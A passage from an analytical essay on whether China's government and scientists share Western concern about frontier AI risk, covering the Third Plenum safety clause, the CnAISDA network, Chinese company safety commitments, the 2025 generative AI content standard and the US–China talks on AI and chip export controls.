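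The senior scientists also do not speak for everyone who builds the models. When American executives called for slower development in September 2026, researchers at Chinese companies objected, some angrily, according to Exame's *Por que pesquisadores chineses não querem diminuir o ritmo do desenvolvimento* (2026). Zhang Xuanming, who works on Alibaba's Qwen models, wrote that a general pause suits companies that already have resources and threatens to shut out the rest. His objection to a slowdown is compatible with support for thorough safety tests. But Sheehan's 2024 evidence came mostly from professors and heads of institutes, and he noted that Chinese companies had published relatively little safety research.

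### Reading the Third Plenum clause

By late 2023 Chinese leaders had begun to use the scientists' language. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative included the demand for human control, and a few weeks later a vice-minister signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier risks at Britain's AI Safety Summit. Sheehan calls both significant but does not treat the signature as proof of concern. The declaration placed no new duties on its signatories, and Chinese officials had repeatedly said they feared exclusion from international rule-making, so China would have wanted to sign whatever it thought of the dangers.

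The Third Plenum's document of July 2024 is better evidence because the party wrote it mainly for its own officials. The official English version calls on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", while Sheehan offers "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system" as a more direct translation. His version sounds more like something a regulator would run. Neither translation specifies the danger, and the Chinese word *anquan* doesn't clarify it.

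Sheehan infers the clause's meaning from its position in the passage on public safety. That passage is part of a large section on national security, which on its own might suggest espionage or foreign threats, but the surrounding clauses mostly concern events that could injure many people at once. A rule about what chatbots write would be out of place in a plan for managing such events. Sheehan therefore concludes with confidence that the clause is not about content, and with less confidence that it refers to threats on the scale of industrial disasters or epidemics.

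This careful reading rules out critics' most common interpretation, but it can't identify the danger more precisely. The passage could refer to a model that helps someone make a pathogen, or to a faulty system in a chemical plant, which involves no frontier AI. The provision immediately before the clause calls for a stronger cybersecurity system. Sheehan finds that provision vague, but its position also allows the reading that the drafters saw AI as an extension of network security and were thinking of hackers.

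The party's commentaries did not resolve the matter. An official explainer listed risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", none of which is a frontier risk in the Western sense. A later article in the *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the party's Central Committee, came much closer to that sense, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models safe and controllable. Sheehan identifies the article only by the newspaper, but three researchers who later studied China's safety institutions for Carnegie added that its author was a senior government official in Jiangsu province. The newspaper is very unlikely to print an interpretation that the leadership rejects, but a provincial official's interpretation carries less weight than the explainer that accompanied the decision.

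Sheehan's earlier work describes a precedent for such a clause. In December 2020 the Central Committee mentioned recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in a long list of legal tasks. The CAC published draft rules on recommendation algorithms less than nine months later and on deepfakes within fourteen months, and it had finished both sets by the end of 2022. A few words in a party document can therefore lead to binding rules quickly. But the CAC had already been working on both subjects and had probably helped to get them onto the list. In 2024 no agency had a comparable record on frontier risk, and Sheehan described several parts of the state as competing to lead on AI governance.

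He also reports that Chinese advisers often repeat a saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. In his judgement, the leaders feared falling behind the United States at least as much as they feared AI, and he expected work on capabilities and safety to rise together.

Later Carnegie research complicates the idea of steady growth in concern. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe Chinese policy since 2017 as cycling between control and growth, depending on how the leaders see China's technology and economy. Two years of rising attention to safety could be one phase of such a cycle. Concern about AI can also grow without concern about frontier risk. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan reports that fear of mass unemployment rose sharply over two years among the public, policy specialists and, as far as he can tell,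 senior officials. The official explainer of 2024 included employment among the risks, so a count of Chinese statements of concern about AI will include many unrelated to loss of control.

### A safety institute for foreign visitors

In the same 2024 article, Sheehan wrote that a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, whose core job was to test frontier models, would be a stronger signal than the clause. China had none at the time. That November, ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* noted China's absence from the institutes' first international conference, though several government-linked Chinese bodies were doing similar work. CnAISDA made its public debut three months later, at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Just before the launch, DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* reported finding only a few mentions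 of it on Chinese social media and described its leadership as unclear.

Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) give the fullest account in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie paper based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. They trace the idea of a Chinese institute to a small group of well-connected people who wanted a counterpart to the British and American ones. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists publicly welcomed the suggestion. New institutes then opened in Beijing and Shanghai, websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute, and rival groups seem to have competed for the role. In September the scientist Zeng Yi showed a United Nations audience a slide with the name CnAISDA now uses in Chinese.

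CnAISDA is made up of existing institutions. Tsinghua University is at its centre and provides its address and telephone number. Other members include the Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT. The researchers were surprised to find CCID among the members. It is an industry ministry body that coordinates trade associations, including the one for semiconductors, and has little record in AI policy. They suggest that CCID may provide administrative support or argue for development among members who care more about safety.

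Its leading figures, including Yao and Xue, are unusually well connected. Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has warned the UN Security Council about extinction and signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the same danger. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who now leads a Tsinghua research centre, does not appear on the association's website but has publicly championed it. In an article on the launch, she asked the leading AI powers to cooperate on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, and she defended open models against Bengio's warnings, arguing that their transparency makes problems easier to find.

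The researchers contrasted these names with a long list of things that CnAISDA lacked. They could identify no staff, research teams or budget of its own, while Britain's institute had more than a hundred staff and about £50 million a year. CnAISDA's website was only in English. It did not test models, although CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy each ran their own tests, some on harm to the national image and others on dangerous chemicals. Its relation to the state was also unclear. Fu wrote that it had government support, but the researchers could only guess that this came from the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency.

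Observers disagree about the reason for this loose design. Singer and colleagues see it as a political calculation, because a network lets the government send experts abroad without choosing a winner among them or imposing tests on its own companies. Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit* suggests that Chinese research institutions had no agreed leader on AI safety and that the government had not made up its mind. If the design is deliberate, CnAISDA should stay roughly as it is, but if it reflects indecision, the network may be a first step towards a body with real powers.

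The Carnegie researchers distinguish the motives of the people in CnAISDA from those of the government behind it. The experts, they write, appear genuinely concerned about catastrophe, while the government's backing probably comes mainly from a wish to take part in international discussions. This leaves the state's own concern unproven, even in the institution that best represents the scientists' success. That motive may also explain why the state would fund participation in discussions abroad but not a laboratory at home.

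The text that CnAISDA presented in Paris fits both motives. It gives the United Nations, Beijing's preferred forum, the central role in governance and proposes that safety institutes cooperate alongside it. The English version also calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans. The Chinese version names the same risks and calls for early warning of such systems, but does not mention thresholds. The difference is small, though a threshold is something developers could be asked to meet. The mention of existential risk in the Chinese text is evidence against the idea that the phrase was only for foreigners.

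Singer and colleagues thought that CnAISDA's supporters might already have influence with China's top leaders. They cited the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI, whose official summary called for systems of monitoring, warning and emergency response. The timing and language are suggestive, but the Third Plenum had listed AI alongside disasters and epidemics months before CnAISDA existed, so the leaders could have reached the same position without its help.

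They also proposed treating the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July as a test of how seriously top leaders took frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. In October, the same three researchers reported the result in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025), an article for the online magazine AI Frontiers. They found progress mostly outside the government. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI had published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models that used software from the British institute. CnAISDA had hosted panels on subjects such as the technical verification of agreements, which many in the audience were probably hearing about for the first time. The premier, Li Qiang, backed a new World AI Cooperation Organization at the conference, and the researchers saw China's diplomacy turning increasingly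 towards spreading AI around the world.

CnAISDA had changed little. An official of the planning agency had by then publicly confirmed that the government supported it, which answered one of the questions from June, but it still lacked dedicated staff, a budget and a Chinese-language website. In the AI Frontiers article, the researchers called it "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system" and wrote that it had taken little substantive action against global risks. They also warned against mistaking relative progress for a high level of concern, since Chinese safety work remained far less mature than American work. More than a year had passed since the Third Plenum called for supervision, longer than the CAC took to draft its algorithm rules after the party's 2020 instruction.

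### From common concern to "AI safety in parallel"

Carnegie's policy advice has been more modest than its evidence might suggest. In 2024, Sheehan called binding agreements a long shot because each government has good reason to distrust the other and will be keener to get the technology first the more powerful it looks. He favoured narrow technical exchanges, but thought even these required both governments to recognise a common threat, which he considered closer to happening than a year earlier. His reading of the plenum clause was part of his argument for dialogue.

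In their study of CnAISDA, Singer and colleagues add a reason why countries might converge without a treaty. They argue that safety ideas spread most easily when they serve a country's own interests, and that foreigners should help Chinese institutions take up shared technical concerns for the institutions' own purposes. Washington also created an obstacle in March 2025 when it put the Beijing Academy of AI, a CnAISDA member, on the Entity List, which restricts trade with named foreign organisations. The listing does not forbid conversation, but a cautious American laboratory might avoid any contact.

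In July 2026, after Trump and Xi had agreed to a new official dialogue, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) turned these ideas into a recommendation called "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did. Dialogue would spread methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as finding new pathogens or evading a human operator, and would let each side see what safeguards the other had. Without that knowledge, Sheehan argues, leaders in both capitals will assume that the other side has abandoned safety to win.

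An American explanation of how to test for an ability could help a Chinese laboratory build it, or the reverse. Sheehan suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. A technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would probably be worth sharing even with an adversary, and where an exchange looked riskier the two sides could discuss only general approaches. The percentages are illustrative, and there is not yet an agreed way to measure either one. He also thinks the United States could learn from China's experience of registering and testing models, though not from its censorship.

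Sheehan treats binding agreements as "a bonus" and rules out relaxing export controls on chips in return for Chinese promises about safety. He argues that a half-hearted concession would not produce safe systems, and that American negotiators should walk away if Chinese officials want only relief from the controls.

Sheehan argued in 2024 that the two governments needed some shared recognition of the danger before they could usefully talk. In 2026 he treats the talks partly as a way of finding out whether that recognition exists, so his case for dialogue depends less on research into Chinese opinion. An American delegation cannot simply believe officials who claim to take a risk "very seriously", but he thinks conversation often makes clear whether they have studied the risk and worked on safeguards. The test is sensible, but its result depends heavily on who attends. Yao or Xue would pass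 easily, though the Americans could have learned as much from published papers. Diplomats might fail even if a ministry at home were drafting serious rules. Sheehan accepts that understanding a risk does not guarantee action, and that his modest approach "might well prove insufficient" if AI advances quickly enough.

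## The objection that safety in China means political control

Sheehan's test of whether Chinese officials take a risk seriously works only if both delegations have the same risk in mind. Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, thinks Western readers have assumed this too quickly. In July 2025, shortly after Beijing announced a plan for governing AI worldwide, he criticised the idea that Chinese and Western views of safety were converging. He attributed it to Sheehan and to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us".

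Colville supports dialogue on catastrophic risks. His first objection is that the party wants AI as a source of national strength, and this limits what any Chinese company or scientist can do, whatever they privately believe. His second is that parts of what the state calls AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". He cites the strategist Benjamin Hilton, whose list of catastrophic AI risks includes AI that helps authoritarian governments manipulate information and shape public opinion. If Hilton is right, a developer who meets the Chinese state's political requirements adds to one of the dangers that safety work should reduce.

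Clark and Colville could both be right, because they were looking at different people. In issue 422 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark discussed a study in which researchers at Shanghai AI Lab tested about 20 Chinese and Western models. The study is good evidence of what those researchers worry about. Colville's evidence comes from regulators.

Other critics share Colville's view, and some go further. A second China Media Project article warns readers not to let China's many regulations and promises "mesmerize" them, and names Concordia AI as a group that amplifies those promises. It says readers should compare the regulations and promises with safety failures that nobody has fixed. Open Forum's *‘AI safety’ also means protection from authoritarian abuse* argues that democracies should make human rights a key element of AI safety. It draws on research with the Human Rights Foundation that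 found Chinese models censor sensitive images as well as text. An article in The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's site, calls for global standards that ban undisclosed political censorship in AI models. Beijing would be very unlikely to accept talks on those terms.

### What 17 companies signed

Colville's main example is the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, which 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu AI and a subsidiary of ByteDance. They agreed to appoint safety teams and to test models before release by red-teaming, in which experts try to provoke a system into harmful behaviour. They also promised to protect data and infrastructure, disclose their models' limitations and study frontier safety, including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents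 and robots.

In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) compared this text with the commitments that a mostly Western group of developers made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul. Singer found "strong similarity" between the two texts, including some identical wording, and concluded that the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one. He described "a surprising consensus among leading AI developers in both countries" on the need for safeguards.

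Singer thought the domestic framing was normal. He wrote that China often launches its own initiative in party language before joining a foreign one, as it had done shortly before signing the Bletchley Declaration. Like Sheehan, he thought the alliance's pledges might be an early sign of regulation.

He acknowledged a large difference, however. In Seoul, companies agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and to decide in advance what they would do if a model reached them. The Chinese signatories agreed only to define "realistic safety risk baselines" for themselves. Their text does not mention biological weapons or any other specific catastrophe, and it prioritizes testing large models' general reasoning and performance in fields such as education, medicine and finance. Singer suggested that the government did not want to appear to restrict AI while it was trying to revive the economy. Because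 red-teaming can be used to look for almost any problem, the two groups of companies agreed more about methods than about dangers.

Colville searched the rules that the same companies had to follow for the dangers missing from their commitments. He argued that the companies knew about the national standard for generative AI when they signed, because TC260 had been preparing it since at least February 2024. He also counted ten of the 17 companies among the organisations that drafted it. The standard's list of drafters supports that count if a subsidiary such as Alibaba Cloud is counted as its parent company. Colville concluded that "safety and security" in the commitments probably meant a party-led programme that puts political security first.

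### The generative AI standard

The final text is the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). Colville dates it to March and credits the CAC, but according to the document, two standards and market regulators issued it on 25 April. TC260 was responsible for drafting the standard, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers services that generate content for the public, mainly those that could shape public opinion or mobilise people.

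An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups, the first of which is eight violations of "socialist core values". These include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, undermining national unity and social stability, and promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or pornography. The other groups are nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial offences such as infringing intellectual property, seven violations of individual rights such as defamation, and two kinds of poor answer in sensitive services such as medicine. Western developers also try to block much of this material. Political offences are a small part of the list, but some are vague enough to cover almost any criticism of the state.

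To test a model's answers, the developer compiles at least 2,000 questions, covering every language and type of content the service offers, and updates them at least once a month. At least 50 questions must cover each risk in the core values and discrimination groups, and at least 20 must cover each of the other risks. These minimums add up to 400 questions on core values and 450 on discrimination, so a developer could comply with a test in which less than a quarter of the questions were about politics. The developer then samples at least 1,000 of the questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers must contain none of the 31 risks.

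Colville writes that the standard requires this question bank. However, the question bank appears in an appendix of reference methods, while the main text requires the 90% pass rate. The difference probably matters little in practice, because a company that wants official approval has little reason to invent another method.

The test also requires the developer to prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not. In sample checks, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot that avoided politics altogether would fail. The model has to discuss the political system without giving any answer that the list of risks forbids, and the easiest way to achieve that is to train it to repeat the official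 position.

A 90% pass rate also suggests that the drafters had harms like offensive remarks in mind. That rate might be acceptable for such remarks, which each do limited damage, but it would be useless for a model that could explain how to make a pathogen, because a user could ask again.

The standard matters to companies because it is tied to the filing that a public AI service needs before release. Its introduction lists support for filing and registration among its purposes. The standard grew out of TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which made the link more explicit by instructing providers to carry out its safety assessment when they filed and to submit the results. The Georgetown University translators of the standard's final version doubt that regulators can enforce its stricter provisions while Chinese companies compete so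 fiercely and release new models so quickly.

Neither text contains actual test questions. Colville took his examples from the set of sample questions that its sellers marketed as a supplement to the standard. The set treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, democratisation in Taiwan as a threat to national unity, and unfavourable foreign opinion of China as a possible risk to national security. The supplement is not an official rule, but a company preparing for inspection would probably study it.

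The history of the standard supports Colville's case more strongly than the sample questions do, although he does not mention it. The February 2024 technical document contained one passage on frontier risk, which covered long-term dangers such as deception and biological weapons. Three months later, the overview in the draft national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024), omitted that passage. The drafters did not restore it in 2025, though they kept the 31 content risks.

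### Three chatbots and a few questions

Colville also questioned three chatbots: GLM-4.5 from Zhipu, Qwen3 from Alibaba and a revised version of DeepSeek's R1. He asked them in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, a subject the sample questions list under threats to national unity. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models named no programmes and said the government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Qwen3 recommended some but added praise for the government's efforts. When Colville used a question about Taiwan from the sample set, Zhipu's model denied that Taiwan had democratised at all.

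These answers show that the companies had trained or filtered their models to follow the party's line on at least some subjects. Colville used R1 through an outside provider, so the political answer probably came from the model's training rather than from a filter in DeepSeek's app.

Colville's test confirms political control, which Sheehan and Concordia do not deny, but it cannot show whether the same companies also guard against frontier risks, mainly because he did not ask about pathogens or cyberattacks. He reports only two questions, both on topics he had good reason to expect would be censored, and no Western model for comparison. He also does not say how often he repeated the questions, although chatbots can answer the same question differently each time. The standard was not yet in force, so he could not have measured its effects, though the similar 2024 document already influenced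 filing.

Anthropic has offered some evidence on that question. After a June 2025 hearing, Representative Haley Stevens sent Clark a written question recalling his testimony that R1 had answered questions about biological weapons with minimal refusal, even when the questioner's intent was clearly malicious (U.S. Congress, 2025). If so, DeepSeek had done more to control what its model wrote about Uyghurs than about weapons, which would fit Colville's argument. But Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and ran the tests itself, and Colville put questions to a later version of R1.

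### Can safety mean both?

Colville's critics can accept nearly everything he found, because the state can censor chatbots and also worry about biological weapons. In a 2024 article for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan had already acknowledged "linguistic pitfalls" in the evidence. Colville notes that two scientists who contributed to the standard had also written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. He takes their participation as a sign that the standard reflects the usual Chinese understanding of safety, but it also suggests that people who write content rules may be concerned about catastrophic risks.

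The February 2024 document is good evidence for this reply because it lists frontier dangers separately from the 31 content risks. Its drafters evidently did not regard deception by an AI system as another kind of forbidden speech. Chinese researchers make a similar distinction, and Concordia AI listed frontier risks apart from "content security" when it described their tests in spring 2024.

Official plans continued to include frontier risks after the passage disappeared from the draft standard. According to Concordia AI, TC260 published a draft plan in January 2025 that covered 24 existing and planned AI safety standards. Those on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks were already approved or in development, and the plan proposed others on loss of control, alignment and the safety of AI agents. That March, a committee under the industry ministry issued its own draft plan, which proposed finishing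 standards on interpretability and agents within two or three years. The drafters of the generative AI standard may therefore have removed the frontier passage because they expected other standards to cover those risks. Colville's case would be much stronger if those standards never appeared, or appeared without tests.

Other documents only partly support the reply. The Third Plenum clause and the 2025 national emergency plan probably do not refer to censorship, but neither specifies a frontier risk.

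The December 2024 commitments are harder to classify. The text mentions neither socialist values nor catastrophic thresholds, so Colville and Singer both had to infer what the companies meant from other evidence. Later events favour Singer's reading. Concordia AI reports that CAICT asked the signatories to describe their safety teams and test data by March 2025, and encouraged them to share their risk evaluation methods. In doing so, it cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out how the two American companies test for dangerous capabilities and would not be needed to enforce socialist values.

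CAICT and its partners then revised the commitments in July 2025, on the same day that Beijing announced the global plan Colville was responding to. According to CAICT's statement, reposted by the Chinese security site Secrss (2025), the revision added the prevention of frontier risks, asking companies to assess how people might abuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent its abuse in high-risk situations. The revision also removed the earlier promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. These changes brought the text closer to Western concern about misuse but reduced its attention to loss of control, and it still set no thresholds.

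Supporters of dialogue have sometimes overlooked these differences between documents. The introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with Brian Tse, credits China with national safety standards that "explicitly address catastrophic risks including loss of control". That description fits TC260's plans, and its separate governance framework contains provisions on keeping AI under human control, but the description does not fit the 2025 generative AI standard that companies encounter when they file a public chatbot.

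Political control also affects discussion of frontier risk but does not prevent it. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examines more than 60 mainland Chinese media sources that discussed four Western essays on advanced AI. Their summaries were generally credible and conveyed the urgency of the originals, but often avoided US–China competition and control by the Communist Party. Chinese readers could therefore learn about most of the dangers that worry Western researchers, but often not the one on Hilton's list that Colville emphasised.

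If the US and Chinese governments promised only to test models for "safety" before release, Beijing could point to its filing system and claim to comply already. A promise to test whether models can help with biological weapons would add a requirement that the 2025 standard lacks.

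## The objection that Beijing uses safety as a bargaining position

Some of Beijing's critics focus on what it hopes to gain from discussing safety more than on what it means by the term. Chris McGuire makes this case most fully in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. McGuire led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council (NSC) under President Biden, and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. He accepts that both countries would suffer if a terrorist group used an AI model to make a biological weapon. But he thinks Chinese leaders worry much more about falling further behind the United States, and that Beijing "views these dialogues as an opportunity to increase its access to technology", mainly American AI chips, which US export controls restrict.

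Other critics suspect that Beijing wants talks for their own sake. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, the former US diplomat Jay Kimmel summarises their argument before answering it. They argue that China gives up little by talking, and that long negotiations help it preserve the status quo it prefers, delay binding rules and look like a responsible power. Kimmel thinks American officials may have similar reasons to talk without acting.

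### The Geneva meeting

McGuire's main evidence is a meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the only official AI talks the two governments had held when he wrote. American officials tried to lower expectations beforehand, telling reporters that they wanted to exchange views on technical risks and explain each country's approach, and were not seeking a joint statement, according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024). One added that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation". They also had complaints to raise, and Martina and Hunnicutt's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* reported an official's view that China's rapid use of AI across civilian, military and security sectors often undermined the safety of the United States and its allies.

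The Chinese foreign ministry announced a looser agenda. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the two sides agreed to discuss the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". The last item was broad enough to include export controls.

Tarun Chhabra of the NSC and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which included Commerce Department officials. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) also lists Chinese officials from the foreign ministry, the party's foreign affairs office, the science ministry, the industry ministry, the main economic planning agency and the CAC.

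Each government published its own account of the meeting. The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said it had raised "concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) notes that the spokesperson did not specify the kind of misuse. The Chinese account, in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), was also polite about the exchange. In it, China called for the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance and stated its "solemn position on the U.S. restrictions and repression".

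American accounts from 2026 are much less polite. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a newspaper report on the new round of diplomacy, describes Chinese delegates dismissing fears of runaway AI as academic and quickly turning to export controls. McGuire writes that Washington sent leading technical experts and Beijing sent "diplomats who complained about U.S. export controls on AI chips". Carnegie's Scott Singer gives much the same account in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), but concludes more mildly that the two sides "expected to have different conversations".

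The contrast between experts and diplomats is too simple. Four of the six Chinese bodies on the White House list, including the CAC, have domestic responsibilities for technology, industry or the economy, but the list doesn't show who spoke or how much they knew. The foreign ministry led the delegation. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some Americans complained privately that the delegation leaned towards diplomats and general policy officials. The White House statement names no American scientists either, only Chhabra and Center, who both held policy posts.

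Both delegations also came with grievances. The United States accused China of misusing AI and refused to negotiate over export controls, even though its delegation included the department that runs them. Chinese officials could reasonably have seen this as an attempt to discuss the risks China posed but not the risks America posed to China. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), published in Singapore a week after the meeting, concluded that AI talks could not be fully separated from the rest of the relationship and that export controls would probably remain a sore point.

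### Concern as performance

Critics sometimes accuse Chinese officials both of not caring about frontier risk and of pretending to care in order to win concessions. The Geneva talks are better evidence for the first accusation. A government hoping to trade safety promises for chips would have reason to sound alarmed about runaway AI, because alarm would make its promises seem more valuable. If the 2026 newspaper report is right, the Chinese delegates sounded unconcerned.

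Julian Gewirtz, a former NSC senior director for China, gives a more convincing account of Beijing's motives in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a May 2026 interview. He recalls that the Biden administration pushed hard to put AI safety on the leaders' agenda and that Beijing at first gave it "the cold shoulder", partly because it was angry about export controls. Chinese officials agreed to talk when they realised that the world expected leadership from the two strongest AI powers and that there was "little downside" for them. On this account, Beijing's agreement to talk is very weak evidence of how worried it was.

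Gewirtz's account also conflicts with McGuire's, though both men worked on China at the NSC under Biden. McGuire writes that the Chinese government "has long sought such a dialogue". If Beijing had seen talks as a route to American chips from the start, it should have welcomed the first invitation. Beijing may have become keener later, once it saw how it could use the talks, but Matt Sheehan, speaking in the same interview, thought the American side was again the one pressing for AI talks in 2026.

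Other observers have accused both governments of talking for show. A commentary in Project Syndicate a few months after Geneva concluded that the two countries would keep paying "lip service to dialogue" because each wanted the world to see it talking. The Carnegie Endowment researchers' explanation of why Beijing backs CnAISDA is consistent with this view.

These explanations apply to the state. For individual scientists, Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that some may warn about AI to be seen as among the world's farsighted technical thinkers, especially if they took up the subject recently and have written little of substance about it. But the paper considers it quite unlikely that Chinese experts make these warnings mainly to deceive foreigners. An expert can seek status and also be worried, so the motive doesn't settle whether the warning is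 sincere.

### Chips for safety

The most concrete form of the objection is about a possible deal in which the United States would relax its limits on chip sales in return for Chinese promises about AI safety. Singer says the idea was rejected in 2024 and should be again. Sheehan and Thorbecke also oppose it, so several of the writers who most want dialogue agree with McGuire on this point.

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist who is also at the Council on Foreign Relations, disagrees. In an interview quoted in Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, he calls the controls "an act of aggression" and argues that they failed to stop China from building powerful AI, so Washington should be willing to trade them for a safety pact. The argument is weaker if the controls have slowed China without stopping it, as McGuire believes. He puts China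 about eight months behind and expects it to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms this year. A trade would also be hard to reverse, because the chips would keep working in Chinese data centres if Beijing broke its promise, and the United States might not learn of the breach.

McGuire would tighten the controls while talking only about safety. He thinks this could stretch the American lead to 18 to 24 months, and that Beijing would then fear American models enough to accept limits on Chinese models in return for limits on American ones. Anthropic also favours tighter controls. According to Domino Theory, it argued in a policy memo that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models sooner and with less testing. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so tighter controls would also help its business. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese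 technology, replied that publicly describing China's progress as the result of loopholes and theft would make technical talks on safety harder.

China's nuclear policy is a bad precedent for McGuire's plan. RSIS cites estimates from early 2024 that China had about 500 nuclear warheads and the United States 3,708. China had been far behind for decades, yet McGuire himself says it has long refused to agree to substantive arms control. Kimmel sees China racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating from behind, and considers this the stronger parallel to AI. McGuire attributes the refusal partly to China never having gone through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which he says made American and Soviet leaders serious about limits. But if it takes a crisis to change Beijing's mind, a longer American lead might not be enough.

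Other evidence counts against the idea that Beijing comes to AI talks mainly for chips. Washington approved limited sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, in January 2026. But Gewirtz said in the ChinaTalk interview that Chinese regulators were stopping the country's own laboratories from buying Nvidia chips because they worried about giving the United States leverage. Beijing might still want more advanced chips or the equipment to make its own, but it was evidently prepared to slow its companies down to avoid depending on America.

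The second is the Biden–Xi statement of November 2024 on nuclear weapons, which China made without getting relief from the export controls. McGuire calls it a sensible step but no model for harder agreements, since there is no other military use of AI that both countries would willingly give up. In the Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), MacCarthy and Schonander treat the statement as a model because, they argue, each government already thought the policy was in its own interest and the two sides negotiated only when and how to announce it. Both readings are compatible with Beijing agreeing to things it wants anyway, which is roughly what Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" requires.

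### Talks that stop for other reasons

Even sincere dialogue is of little use if one side walks out whenever it is angry about something else. Kimmel's list of failures starts in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China responded by suspending talks on climate change and several military and law enforcement dialogues. The climate suspension is an awkward precedent for AI because climate change is also a danger that crosses borders. Beijing had also pulled back after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a US spy plane collided with a Chinese jet in 2001.

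Crisis channels have failed too. During the spy balloon incident of 2023, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a line the two countries had set up for such emergencies, but the Chinese military didn't connect the call. Kimmel fears that a hotline for AI incidents would fail in the same way.

The history of the AI talks is less one-sided. In the 2026 newspaper report, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security advisor, recalls urging the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue. Gewirtz says that Vice-President JD Vance and other officials then mocked AI safety, and that the United States "didn't even want" to discuss it with China. RSIS had warned in May 2024 that a second Trump administration might suspend the talks. Washington also hadn't invited China to the safety institutes' first conference that November. American disdain for AI safety,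 more than Chinese anger over Taiwan, seems to explain why official talks didn't resume in 2025.

No official AI dialogue has yet been through a crisis over Taiwan, so it is unclear whether one would survive. The Brookings talks with Tsinghua continued through periods of high tension, but they are unofficial, and suspending them would send a weaker message from Beijing than suspending official talks.

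Experience with these breakdowns may explain why former officials are more pessimistic than the scholars who attend unofficial meetings. Kimmel asked seven former US officials with experience of official dialogues under Obama, Trump and Biden, and six participants in unofficial talks or AI safety work, to rate 12 possible topics for an official dialogue. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable. The officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. Most of the thirteen were Kimmel's own professional contacts, so the results are a rough guide at best.

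### Limits that bind only one side

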